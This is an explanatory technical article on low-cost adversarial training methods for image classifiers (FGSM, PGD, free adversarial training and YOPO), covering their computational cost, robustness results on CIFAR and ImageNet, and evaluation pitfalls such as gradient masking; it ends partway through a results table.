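# Cheap adversarial training: free, fast and single-step methods

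## What adversarial training is and why it is expensive

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify images correctly even when an attacker has altered them slightly to cause a mistake. At each training step, a procedure called the inner attack searches for a small change to each image that raises the network's error, and the network then learns from the changed images. The method is one of the few defences that have withstood strong attacks, but it is slow because creating the changed images usually takes several times as much computation as learning from them. From 2019 onwards, researchers proposed versions that need less computation, some of which need about as much as ordinary training.

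Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) sort attackers by knowledge and aim in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and look at the outputs. An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Work on cheap adversarial training mostly deals with white-box, untargeted attacks, which are the hardest to defend against.

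### The perturbation budget and the min-max objective

The perturbation budget, written ε, is usually a limit on how much any single pixel value may change. With a budget of 8/255, each value can change by at most 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. The largest absolute change to any one value is the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, so papers use the terms ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ∞ robustness.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why such small changes do so much damage. Given an image x plus a perturbation δ, a linear unit with weights w outputs w·x + w·δ. To increase this output as much as the budget allows, the attacker sets each entry of δ to +ε or −ε, matching the sign of the corresponding weight. The output then grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. Images in CIFAR-10,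 a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each. With ε = 8/255, the output grows by about 96m, although no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers favour nearly linear components because these are easier to train, and the argument carries over well enough for the attack to work.

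Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that nearly all later work adopts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, (x, y) is an image and its true label drawn from the data, and L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low under that perturbation.

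Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so practitioners run an attack, treat its output as the worst case and update the weights on it. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth, the gradient at the true worst case gives a valid direction for improving the outer objective. But common networks violate the smoothness condition, and an attack only approximates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experimental evidence that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

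### One step or many

The cheapest useful attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from their linear argument:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image once, then moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, which is a linear model, this gives exactly the worst perturbation within the budget. For a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so it may no longer be accurate over a full-sized step.

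Projected gradient descent with K steps (PGD-K) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\big)\Big),\qquad t=0,\dots,K-1$$

The starting perturbation is zero or a random point inside the budget, α is the step size, and clipping brings any value beyond ε back to the limit. For their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Without clipping, seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14 levels, which exceeds the budget of 8.

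They also had a reason to think PGD was strong enough. When they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around a single image, it found many different perturbations, but the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not find perturbations with much higher loss. This is evidence about typical cases, and PGD could still miss rare, isolated perturbations.

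### Counting the cost

The computation in training can be counted in passes, where one pass is a forward and a backward computation through the whole network. Ordinary training needs one pass for each minibatch, the small group of images used for a single weight update. FGSM training needs two, the first to compute the image gradient and the second to update the weights on the attacked images. PGD-K training needs K + 1, with K for the attack and one for the update. PGD-7 therefore needs eight passes, seven of which go into making images that are used once and discarded. Each attack step starts from the result of the previous one, so the images can be split across extra hardware, but the steps of one attack must run in sequence.

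Measured training times are a little lower than the count of passes predicts. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7, a ratio of 6.9. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, PGD-2 took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 3 times by the count, and PGD-7 took 6.4 times as long. Attack passes can skip the gradients for the weights, which probably explains part of the difference.

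PGD-7 training of one CIFAR-10 network took about four days on a single Titan X graphics processor (GPU). Most groups could not run PGD training on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, spread it over 53 workers, including three spares. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used 128 V100 GPUs to train against a 30-step attack, which takes 31 passes per minibatch. Training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer network and about 52 hours for a 152-layer one. The smaller network used nearly 4,900 GPU-hours, or more than six months on one V100. Each figure covers a single run, and developing a new method takes many. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, argued that these computing demands had slowed research, because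 groups could neither scale to large networks nor try new ideas quickly.

### How researchers test robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack and budget. It is an upper limit on the network's real robustness, because a better attack may find errors that this one missed. Testers therefore run PGD for many steps from several random starting points (restarts) and count an image as robust only if every attempt fails. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20.

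A weak attack can be far more misleading than that. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet for their defence, which trains a network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found that raising the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly, and using up to 1,000 steps lowered it to 0.6%. They attacked the released networks, and the defence's inventors replied that the 27.9% came from different, unreleased ones. Even so, the released networks had only made the attack slower to converge.

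This problem is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing towards harmful perturbations although the perturbations still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on such an effect. They broke six completely and one partially. Mądry-style adversarial training was one of the two exceptions and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper also lists symptoms of masking. If a one-step attack beats an iterative attack, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one, the iterative or white-box attack is probably stuck.

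*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in plain PGD. A fixed step size often leaves the search stuck on a plateau. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so multiplying the network's outputs by a large constant can disable the attack without changing any of its decisions.

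Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss unaffected by the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

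Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published networks without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than ten percentage points in 13. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, while Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Under AutoAttack, a gap also appeared between two low-compute methods with nearly equal reported accuracy. Free adversarial training fell from 46.19% to 41.47% and single-step training from a random start fell from 46.06% to 43.21%, though the reported figures came from different versions of PGD. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

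Two robust accuracies are comparable only when the budget and the attack match. Xie and colleagues' best ImageNet network scored 55.7% under 10 steps of PGD and 42.6% under 2,000. Those attacks had a budget of 16/255 and each targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, which succeeds less often than accepting any wrong class. Shafahi and colleagues obtained about 43% on ImageNet against untargeted attacks at 2/255, so the similar scores don't show which network is more robust.

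### Why researchers dismissed single-step training

If one attack step were enough, adversarial training would avoid most of its extra computation, and the earliest results looked promising. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and its error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, they tested it only against the same kind of single-step attack.

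Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, using a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network rates least likely. Under that attack at 8/255, their network scored 74.5%, close to its accuracy on clean images. When they ran the same attack in many small steps, accuracy fell to 3.0%, hardly better than the 1.8% of an ordinary network. When they trained on FGSM itself, accuracy was higher on attacked images (88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%). FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and the step is so predictable that the network had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation. They called this label leaking.

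Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern on smaller datasets. At large perturbation budgets, their FGSM-trained networks fitted the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and were not robust to PGD. At small budgets, the loss is often close to linear across the permitted range, so FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations and the single step is a reasonable substitute.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) gave the fullest explanation of why training on FGSM images can fail to make a network robust. A network can achieve an equally low loss on these images by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points to a harmless perturbation.

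Tramèr and colleagues found the second outcome in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network, which had learned to make the one-step attack produce weak perturbations. The network's error under this attack at 16/256 was 26.6%, but it rose to 64.8% when they used half the perturbation budget for a random step first, to leave the distorted region. Perturbations computed on this network were also less effective against other, undefended networks, which simply learning to resist the training attack would not explain.

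Adding the random step to training did not seem to help either. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way scored above 90% against the randomised attack but 18.0% against PGD-20. By 2018 the common view was that a network had to be trained on iterative attacks to resist them. Wong and colleagues later overturned that view by using a different random start. They also coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the sudden loss of robustness that can still occur in single-step training.

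### Where the savings can come from

The computation in a training run is the number of epochs (full sweeps through the training images), times the minibatches per epoch, times K + 1 passes per minibatch, times the computation per pass. With the dataset fixed, a method can reduce the computation per gradient, the number of attack steps, or the number of epochs. Methods reduce the computation per gradient by reusing the backward computation of the weight update or by confining most attack steps to the network's first layer. They reduce the number of steps by taking a single step from a well-chosen starting point or by varying the number over the course of training. They reduce the number of epochs mainly through learning-rate schedules first developed to speed up ordinary training. These reductions multiply, so halving the epochs of a PGD-7 run and replacing its seven attack steps with one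 would cut the computation to an eighth, provided the network still came out robust.

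## Free adversarial training: one backward pass for weights and perturbation

An ordinary weight update includes nearly all the computation needed for an attack step. Backpropagation works back from the loss through the network, computing the gradient for each layer's weights. If it continues past the first layer to the pixels, it also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which is all that FGSM or a single step of PGD needs. PGD training computes the two gradients in separate passes. Shafahi and colleagues designed free adversarial training to use both gradients from every pass, for one attack step and one weight update.

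### The algorithm line by line

The method is called Free-m, where m is the number of times it uses each minibatch in a row. It begins with random weights θ and a perturbation δ of zero. For each minibatch of images x with labels y, it repeats three operations m times:

$$(g_\theta,\; g_x) = \nabla_{\theta,\,x}\, L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\, g_\theta$$

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_x)\big)$$

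The first line uses one pass through the network on the perturbed images to compute a weight gradient averaged over the minibatch and a separate gradient with respect to each image. The second line updates the weights with learning rate τ. The third line adds a full FGSM step to the current perturbation and clips the result.

Each pass gives only one attack step, so free adversarial training repeats each minibatch m times to build an attack of several steps. This repetition is known as minibatch replay. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes constant. With m = 8, a 200-epoch schedule becomes 25 sweeps through the data, with eight passes per image in each. That makes 200 passes per image, the same as in ordinary training, while PGD-7 would need 1,600.

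Because δ starts at zero and every step has size ε, each entry of the perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. If the gradient changes sign for an entry at +ε, the entry drops to 0 and needs a second step in the same direction to reach −ε. PGD-7 searches the same region in finer steps of 2/255.

Free-m does not reset δ between minibatches, so each new image starts from the perturbation left by the image it replaces. *SORA* (2026) relates the method to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason why a perturbation for one minibatch should suit the next, and suspected that any non-zero start would work. They tested this with single-step training on CIFAR-10. Starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.4% robust accuracy, a random start gave 44.0%, and a zero start gave 0%.

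### Why the attack lags behind the weights

In PGD training the weights stay fixed while the attack runs, so the finished perturbation is computed against the same weights that the next update will change. Free-m updates the weights after every attack step. If the weights are θ₁ during one replay, one backward pass computes both gradients at θ₁, and the method then moves the weights to θ₂ and the perturbation to δ₂. The next replay trains θ₂ on δ₂, but δ₂ came from a gradient taken at θ₁. The attack is therefore always one weight update out of date, and over m replays it accumulates steps computed on m slightly different networks. This does little harm as long as each update changes the network only slightly.

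The attack is also weaker than the value of m suggests. On the first replay, each image is trained with a perturbation computed for a different image. The perturbation includes one step computed for the image itself on the second replay, two on the third, and so on. With m = 8, only the last replay includes seven such steps, and the average over all eight replays is 3.5. The eighth step is only used on the next minibatch. With m = 1, no image would ever be trained with a perturbation computed for it, so the method needs replay to work.

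### What replay costs

For a fixed number of passes, a larger m means fewer separate visits to each image. A 200-epoch schedule allows 100 visits at m = 2 but only 20 at m = 10. Shafahi and colleagues worried that a larger m might harm accuracy on new images and make the network forget earlier ones. In the worst case, the most informative images of a class would all fall in the first few minibatches, and the network would then train for most of an epoch without them.

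"Adversarial Training for Free!" measured the effect of replay alone by training networks on clean images, replaying each minibatch m times for different values of m. Accuracy fell slightly at small m and much more at large m. Even at m = 16, the networks were more accurate on clean images than PGD-7 networks, which scored 87.3% on CIFAR-10 and 59.9% on CIFAR-100. Free-8 scores only 86.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so replay cannot account for its whole drop in clean accuracy. Much of the drop must come from training on attacked images, which also lowers clean accuracy in PGD training.

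### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main experiments used a 32-layer wide residual network, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and Mądry and colleagues' training settings. For CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with a PGD-7 network that Mądry and colleagues had released. For CIFAR-100, they trained their own PGD-2 and PGD-7 networks. The table gives accuracy in per cent and training time in minutes.

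| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD-20 | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD-20 | CIFAR-100 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 811 |
| Free-2 | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 | 69.2 | 15.4 | 816 |
| Free-4 | 87.8 | 41.2 | 800 | 65.3 | 20.6 | 767 |
| Free-6 | – | – | – | 64.9 | 23.7 | 791 |
| Free-8 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 | 62.1 | 25.9 | 780 |
| Free-10 | 83.9 | 46.3 | 785 | 59.3 | 25.2 | 776 |
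| PGD-2 | – | – | – | 67.9 | 17.1 | 2,053 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 | 59.9 | 22.8 | 5,157 |

Free-8 trained in about a seventh of the time PGD-7 took on CIFAR-10 and was one percentage point more robust, with slightly lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it beat PGD-7 by 2.3 points on clean images and 3.1 points under attack. Raising m from 2 to 8 on CIFAR-10 increased robust accuracy by 12.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.5 points. At m = 10, both accuracies fell, so the extra attack steps no longer made up for the fewer passes over the data.

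Shafahi and colleagues checked their robustness results in several ways. With ten random restarts of the attack, accuracy fell only to 46.3% for Free-8 and 45.5% for PGD-7. Five repeated Free-8 runs averaged 46.5% under 20 restarts, with a spread of about 0.2 points. In plots, the loss around test images looked as smooth for the free-trained network as for the PGD-7 network and rose most steeply in the attack direction, which is evidence against gradient masking. A somewhat larger network trained with m = 10 and bigger minibatches reached 48.0%, matching the best published result of YOPO, a rival method that confines most attack steps to the first layer.

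Other researchers got similar results. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 85.9% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy for Free-8 on CIFAR-10, and 62.1% and 25.4% on CIFAR-100, using a 34-layer wide network. But Free-8's lead over PGD-7 disappeared under Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, where the free-trained network scored about 2.6 points below Mądry and colleagues' network, though it used a fraction of the compute of multi-step training.

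### How free is it?

The method is called "free" because it adds little computation to ordinary training on the same schedule. The Free-m runs on CIFAR-10 took at most 5% longer than ordinary training. But that schedule was long, at about 200 epochs, and by 2019 there were much faster ways to train an ordinary network.

Wong and colleagues applied two of these, a cyclic learning rate and mixed-precision arithmetic, to adversarial training on an 18-layer residual network. A cyclic learning rate rises steadily from zero to a maximum and then falls back, and mixed-precision arithmetic does part of the computation with 16-bit numbers. With the original code and schedule on their hardware, Free-8 took 674 minutes and PGD-7 took 4,966, a ratio of 7.4. With the fast schedules, Free-8 took 20.9 minutes and PGD-7 took 68.8, a ratio of 3.3. PGD-7 was also more accurate, with 82.5% clean and 50.7% robust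 accuracy against 78.4% and 46.2% for Free-8.

In the shortest training runs that reached 45% robust accuracy, PGD-7 took 10 epochs and 17.5 minutes, and Free-8 took 80 epochs and 17.4 minutes. Free-8's 80 epochs count every replay, so both methods made ten sweeps through the data with eight passes each. At this threshold, using the eight passes for eight weight updates with a stale attack was no better than using them for a proper seven-step attack and a single update.

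The learning rate may be part of the reason. Wong and colleagues set each method's maximum learning rate as high as they could without training diverging, which was 0.2 for PGD-7 but only 0.04 for Free-8. Eight updates in a row on the same minibatch push the weights in similar directions, so together they can act like one much larger step. Large learning rates make short schedules possible, and Free-m can't use them as fully.

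Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) ran into the same limitation in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained most methods on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, but Free-8 needed 96, counting each replay as an epoch, to get comparable results. That is 96 passes per image, compared with 90 for 30 epochs of PGD-2, a plain two-step attack with a well-chosen step size. For about the same computation, PGD-2 reached 48.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, while Free-8 stayed below 47.6%.

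### Collapse at larger budgets

Free-m can also suffer catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks on CIFAR-10 at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds each. Up to 6/255, all the methods they compared were about equally robust. At larger budgets, FGSM training overfitted catastrophically, and so did Free-8, though it began to fail at a higher budget than FGSM.

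Stopping training before the collapse preserved some robustness. At large perturbation budgets, Free-8 then did about as well as single-step methods, but both were far behind multi-step training. At 16/255, single-step training from a random start reached 22.2%, while PGD-10 reached 30.7%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Free-8 at 10/255 and above ended up predicting the same class for every image.

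The full-sized attack step is a plausible cause. Each Free-m step is as long as an FGSM step, so it also becomes unreliable as the perturbation budget grows. Replay lets later steps correct earlier ones, which would explain why Free-m lasts longer than FGSM before failing.

### Does updating both at once help on new images?

Adversarially trained networks often do far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, asked whether Free-m narrows this generalisation gap. Their version of Free-m draws a new random perturbation for each minibatch instead of carrying the old one over. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. To give every method the same number of weight updates, they ran PGD-10 training for 200 epochs and Free-m for 200/m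 epochs.

PGD-10 training ended with 95.1% robust accuracy on training images and 43.7% on test images, a gap of 51.4 points. The gap was 17.4 points for Free-4 (63.7% and 46.3%) and 7.4 points for Free-8 (55.6% and 48.2%). On CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy was 20.3% for PGD-10 and 24.9% for Free-8. The free-trained networks also did better under Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain their higher robust accuracy.

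Cheng and colleagues explain the difference through algorithmic stability. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training image barely changes the loss of the resulting network on any attacked image. The size of that change, averaged over the randomness in training, is an upper limit on the expected generalisation gap. For n training images and T weight updates, they derive these limits:

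$$\text{exact worst-case attack: } O\!\left(\Big(\tfrac{T}{n}\Big)^{\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}}\right), \qquad \text{Free-}m\text{: } O\!\left(\frac{T^{\,\mu/(\mu+1)}}{n}\right)$$

$$\lambda=\beta c,\qquad \mu=\beta c\left(1+\frac{\beta c}{m}+\alpha\epsilon\psi\beta\right)^{m-1}$$

Here β measures how quickly the gradients can change, c sets the learning rate, α is the attack's step size, and 1/ψ is the smallest image gradient in training. For a fixed number of epochs, T grows in proportion to n, so the limit for the exact attack stays constant as n grows, while the limit for Free-m shrinks towards zero as n^(−1/(μ+1)).

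The difference comes from how the perturbation responds to a small change in the weights. Two nearly identical networks can have completely different worst-case perturbations for the same image, so training against an exact attack can move their weights in different directions at every update. A perturbation built from a few gradient steps changes only gradually with the weights, so the two networks stay closer together.

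The idea that simultaneous updates generalise better goes back to *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020), which studied min-max problems in general. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) objects that the 2020 paper's bound on the generalisation gap, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples, does not fit the poor generalisation of adversarial training in practice. The newer bound for the exact attack allows a large gap that persists as the training data grow.

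The theory still explains the measurements only weakly. It assumes a smooth loss, a steadily shrinking learning rate and a limit on the perturbation's overall length instead of on the change to each pixel. It also assumes an exact attack, whereas PGD-10 is a short series of gradient steps. The theory compares only upper bounds, and a higher bound doesn't prove a larger gap. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for single-step training, which updates perturbation and weights in turn, so the simultaneous update cannot be essential. The constant μ also grows with m, which loosens the bound, but the measured gap shrank from 17.4 points at m = 4 to 5.8 at m = 10.

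A simpler explanation is that the network had far more opportunity to memorise the images in PGD-10 training, which used each one 200 times, than in Free-8, which used each one 25 times. Cheng and colleagues' results with early stopping support this. A quarter of the way through the schedule, PGD-10 training had a gap of only 6.6 points and 47.1% robust accuracy on test images, better than its final 43.7% and close to the best Free-m result. Free-4 at the same stage had a smaller gap, 1.6 points, but only 35.4% robust accuracy on test images. Free-8 still needs less computation than the shortened PGD-10 run, 200 passes per image against 550, but most of its advantage in robustness disappears. The 2019 comparison probably favoured Free-8 for the same reason, since its PGD-7 network had trained for about 200 epochs.

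Simultaneous updates also work with other training objectives. TRADES trains a network to classify clean images correctly while giving similar outputs for each image and its attacked copy. Cheng and colleagues built a free version with m = 4 and ran it five times. On CIFAR-10 it reached 49.8% robust accuracy, compared with 50.4% for ordinary TRADES, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. It also cut the generalization gap from 35.3 points to 11.4.

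### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Free-m when they need many robust networks or a familiar baseline. *SORA* compares Free-8, trained for ten sweeps through the data, with other methods. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used Free-4 to train 36 ImageNet networks at 2/255, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Their 50-layer residual network reached 31.5% accuracy under PGD-20, well below the 43% that Shafahi and colleagues had reported for the same architecture, budget and m. One possible reason is that they used an attack step of 0.6/255 instead of the full 2/255. With the smaller step, the three steps before an image's last replay can change a pixel value by at most 1.8/255 in total, too little to move its perturbation from -2/255 to 2/255.

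Awad and colleagues tested whether attacks made on robust networks also fool other networks. They generated perturbations of up to 16/255 on four small networks and applied them to eight larger ones. When the source and target networks were both adversarially trained, the targets classified 13.2% of the images correctly, compared with 48.1% when the attack came from ordinary networks. They attribute the effect to adversarial training in general, but every robust network in the study was trained with Free-4. Cheng and colleagues had found that perturbations made on free-trained networks transferred better than those made on PGD-trained or single-step-trained ones, so part of the effect may be specific to Free-m.

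## YOPO: confining the attack to the first layer

Free adversarial training takes its attack steps from backward passes that the weight updates need anyway. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), published at about the same time, introduced YOPO, a method in which most attack steps add very little computation. YOPO exploits the fact that an attacker changes only the pixels, and only the first layer of the network takes pixels as input. The perturbation reaches every later layer through the first layer's output.

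### Splitting the gradient

Call the first layer f₀ and the rest of the network g. The loss on an image x with perturbation δ is then L(g(f₀(x + δ)), y), and the chain rule splits its gradient into factors:

$$\nabla_\delta L \;=\; \underbrace{\nabla_{g} L\cdot\nabla_{f_0}\, g}_{p}\;\cdot\;\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta)$$

Zhang and colleagues call p the slack variable. It is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing p takes a full pass through the network because it depends on every layer. The remaining factor involves only the first layer, which accounts for a tiny share of the computation in a deep network.

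PGD recomputes both parts at every step. YOPO computes p once, freezes it and makes n updates with it:

$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(p\cdot\nabla_\delta f_0(x+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

The first of these updates is an ordinary PGD step, since p is still exact. The later ones are approximations, because δ has changed since p was computed.

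### The algorithm and its cost

YOPO-m-n processes each minibatch as follows:

1. Start δ at a random point inside the budget.
2. Run a full pass on x + δ to obtain p.
3. Keep p fixed and update δ n times through the first layer.
4. Add the weight gradient at the new x + δ to a running total U.
5. Carry out steps 2 to 4 m times in all, then update the weights once, using U.

The weight gradient in step 4 and the next value of p use the same perturbed image, so one pass can compute both. Followed literally, the steps require an extra pass for the last weight gradient, but Zhang and colleagues count m passes per minibatch, and their training times are consistent with that count.

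YOPO-5-3 therefore makes 15 perturbation updates with 5 full passes. PGD-10 makes 10 updates and needs 11 passes, including the one for the weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing m × n slightly larger than the number of PGD steps it replaces.

PGD training also discards the weight gradients at its intermediate perturbations and learns only from the final one. YOPO adds the gradients from all m perturbations into a sum, U, so the network also learns from the intermediate ones. Zhang and colleagues expected this to reduce the number of epochs needed. They divided the learning rate by m to account for the sum.

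### The optimal-control argument

Zhang and colleagues arrived at YOPO through control theory, which studies how to steer a system that changes over time. They treat the layers as moments in time and the values passing through the network as the state of the system. The trainer chooses the weights at every layer, whereas the attacker acts only once, at the start, by choosing δ. Training is then a two-player game in which the trainer tries to lower the final loss and the attacker tries to raise it.

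Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that an optimal solution to such a problem must satisfy. It attaches to each layer a quantity called the Hamiltonian. Leaving out any penalty on the weights, this is

$$H_t = p_{t+1}\cdot f_t(x_t,\theta_t)$$

where x_t is the input to layer t, θ_t is its weights and p_{t+1} is a set of prices on the layer's outputs. Each price measures how much the final loss would fall if that output rose slightly. Up to a constant factor, the prices are the ordinary backpropagated gradients with the sign reversed, so p₁ corresponds to YOPO's slack variable. At the optimum, the weights of each layer maximize that layer's Hamiltonian, and the perturbation minimizes H₀, which contains only the first layer.

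The principle justifies looking for the perturbation in the first layer once the right adjoint variables are known, but it does not justify freezing them, because it uses their values at the optimum, which depend on δ through the whole network. It is also only a necessary condition, so a perturbation can satisfy it without being the worst one. Its proof assumes that each layer is twice differentiable, which rules out the ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero and has a kink at zero.

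The control theory isn't needed to derive the practical algorithm. The slides for *You Only Propagate Once* offer a "simpler understanding" of YOPO as PGD split after the first layer, which is the chain-rule argument above.

### When the frozen gradient goes stale

The slack variable p describes the later layers' response at the perturbation where YOPO computed it. As δ moves away, ReLU units switch on or off and the output probabilities change, so p becomes less accurate. Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* that for smooth networks the error in p is at most a constant times α(n − 1), the farthest δ can move before the last update. With steps of 2/255, that distance is 4/255 for YOPO-5-3 and 8/255 for YOPO-3-5, which equals the whole perturbation budget in the CIFAR-10 experiments.

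Seidman and colleagues then derived an upper limit on how far the attack remains from the worst case, measured by the squared gradient at the best perturbation it finds. In simplified form:

$$\mathcal{E}(m,n)=A\,\rho^{\,mn+1}+B\,\alpha^2(n-1)^2,\qquad 0<\rho<1$$

The first term shrinks as the number of updates grows, and the second grows as p becomes stale. More full passes (m) always lower the limit, but more updates per pass (n) lower it only up to a point. In the YOPO paper's MNIST experiments, with m fixed at 5 or 10, robust accuracy dropped quickly once n passed a certain value.

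The formula is a poor guide to choosing n for a real network. It assumes that the layers are smooth and that the loss has a single peak within the budget. The constant B can also grow exponentially with the number of layers.

In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) raised a more basic objection. Zhang and colleagues used the first convolution of their residual networks as f₀, and a convolution is linear. A linear layer has the same gradient at every input, so with p frozen, all n updates push each pixel value in the same direction. Three steps of 2/255 then equal one step of 6/255, even with clipping. On CIFAR-10, YOPO-5-3 is therefore a five-step PGD attack with steps of 6/255, combined with accumulated weight gradients. YOPO-3-5 is a three-step attack with steps of 10/255, which is larger than the budget.

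Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the extra updates help when f₀ is not linear. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large while perturbing the vectors that represent words, aiming to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than robustness. For YOPO, they used everything up to the end of the first transformer block as f₀ and divided the step size by n to keep the total movement equal. They compared it with their own method, FreeLB, which keeps YOPO's accumulated weight gradients but drops the first-layer updates. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, YOPO with two or three updates per pass scored 87.1% and FreeLB scored 88.1%. The difference is within the variation between runs, but FreeLB also scored higher on the other two tasks, so the extra updates brought no visible benefit.

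### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained a small seven-layer network with a perturbation budget of about 77/255. YOPO-5-10 reached 96.3% robust accuracy against PGD-40 within 250 seconds of training, while PGD-40 training took more than 1,250 seconds to reach 96.6%. Training with fewer PGD steps gave much lower robust accuracy, 77.0% for PGD-10 and 42.4% for PGD-5. YOPO's speed-up of about five is less than the ratio of passes, 41 to 5, probably because 50 first-layer updates take noticeable time in such a small network.

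The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8/255 and two residual networks, an 18-layer one and a wide 34-layer one. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD-20, and the wide network's training time in minutes.

| Training | 18-layer clean | 18-layer robust | Wide clean | Wide robust | Wide time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 95.0 | 0.0 | 233 |
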